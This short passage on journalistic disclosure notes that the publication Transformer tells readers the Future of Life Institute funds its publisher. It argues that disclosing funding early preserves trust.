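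The timing of a disclosure also matters. Transformer, which covers these groups closely, tells readers that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher, so they can take that into account as they read. Readers who learned of the funding a year later from an opponent would wonder what else the publication had left out.
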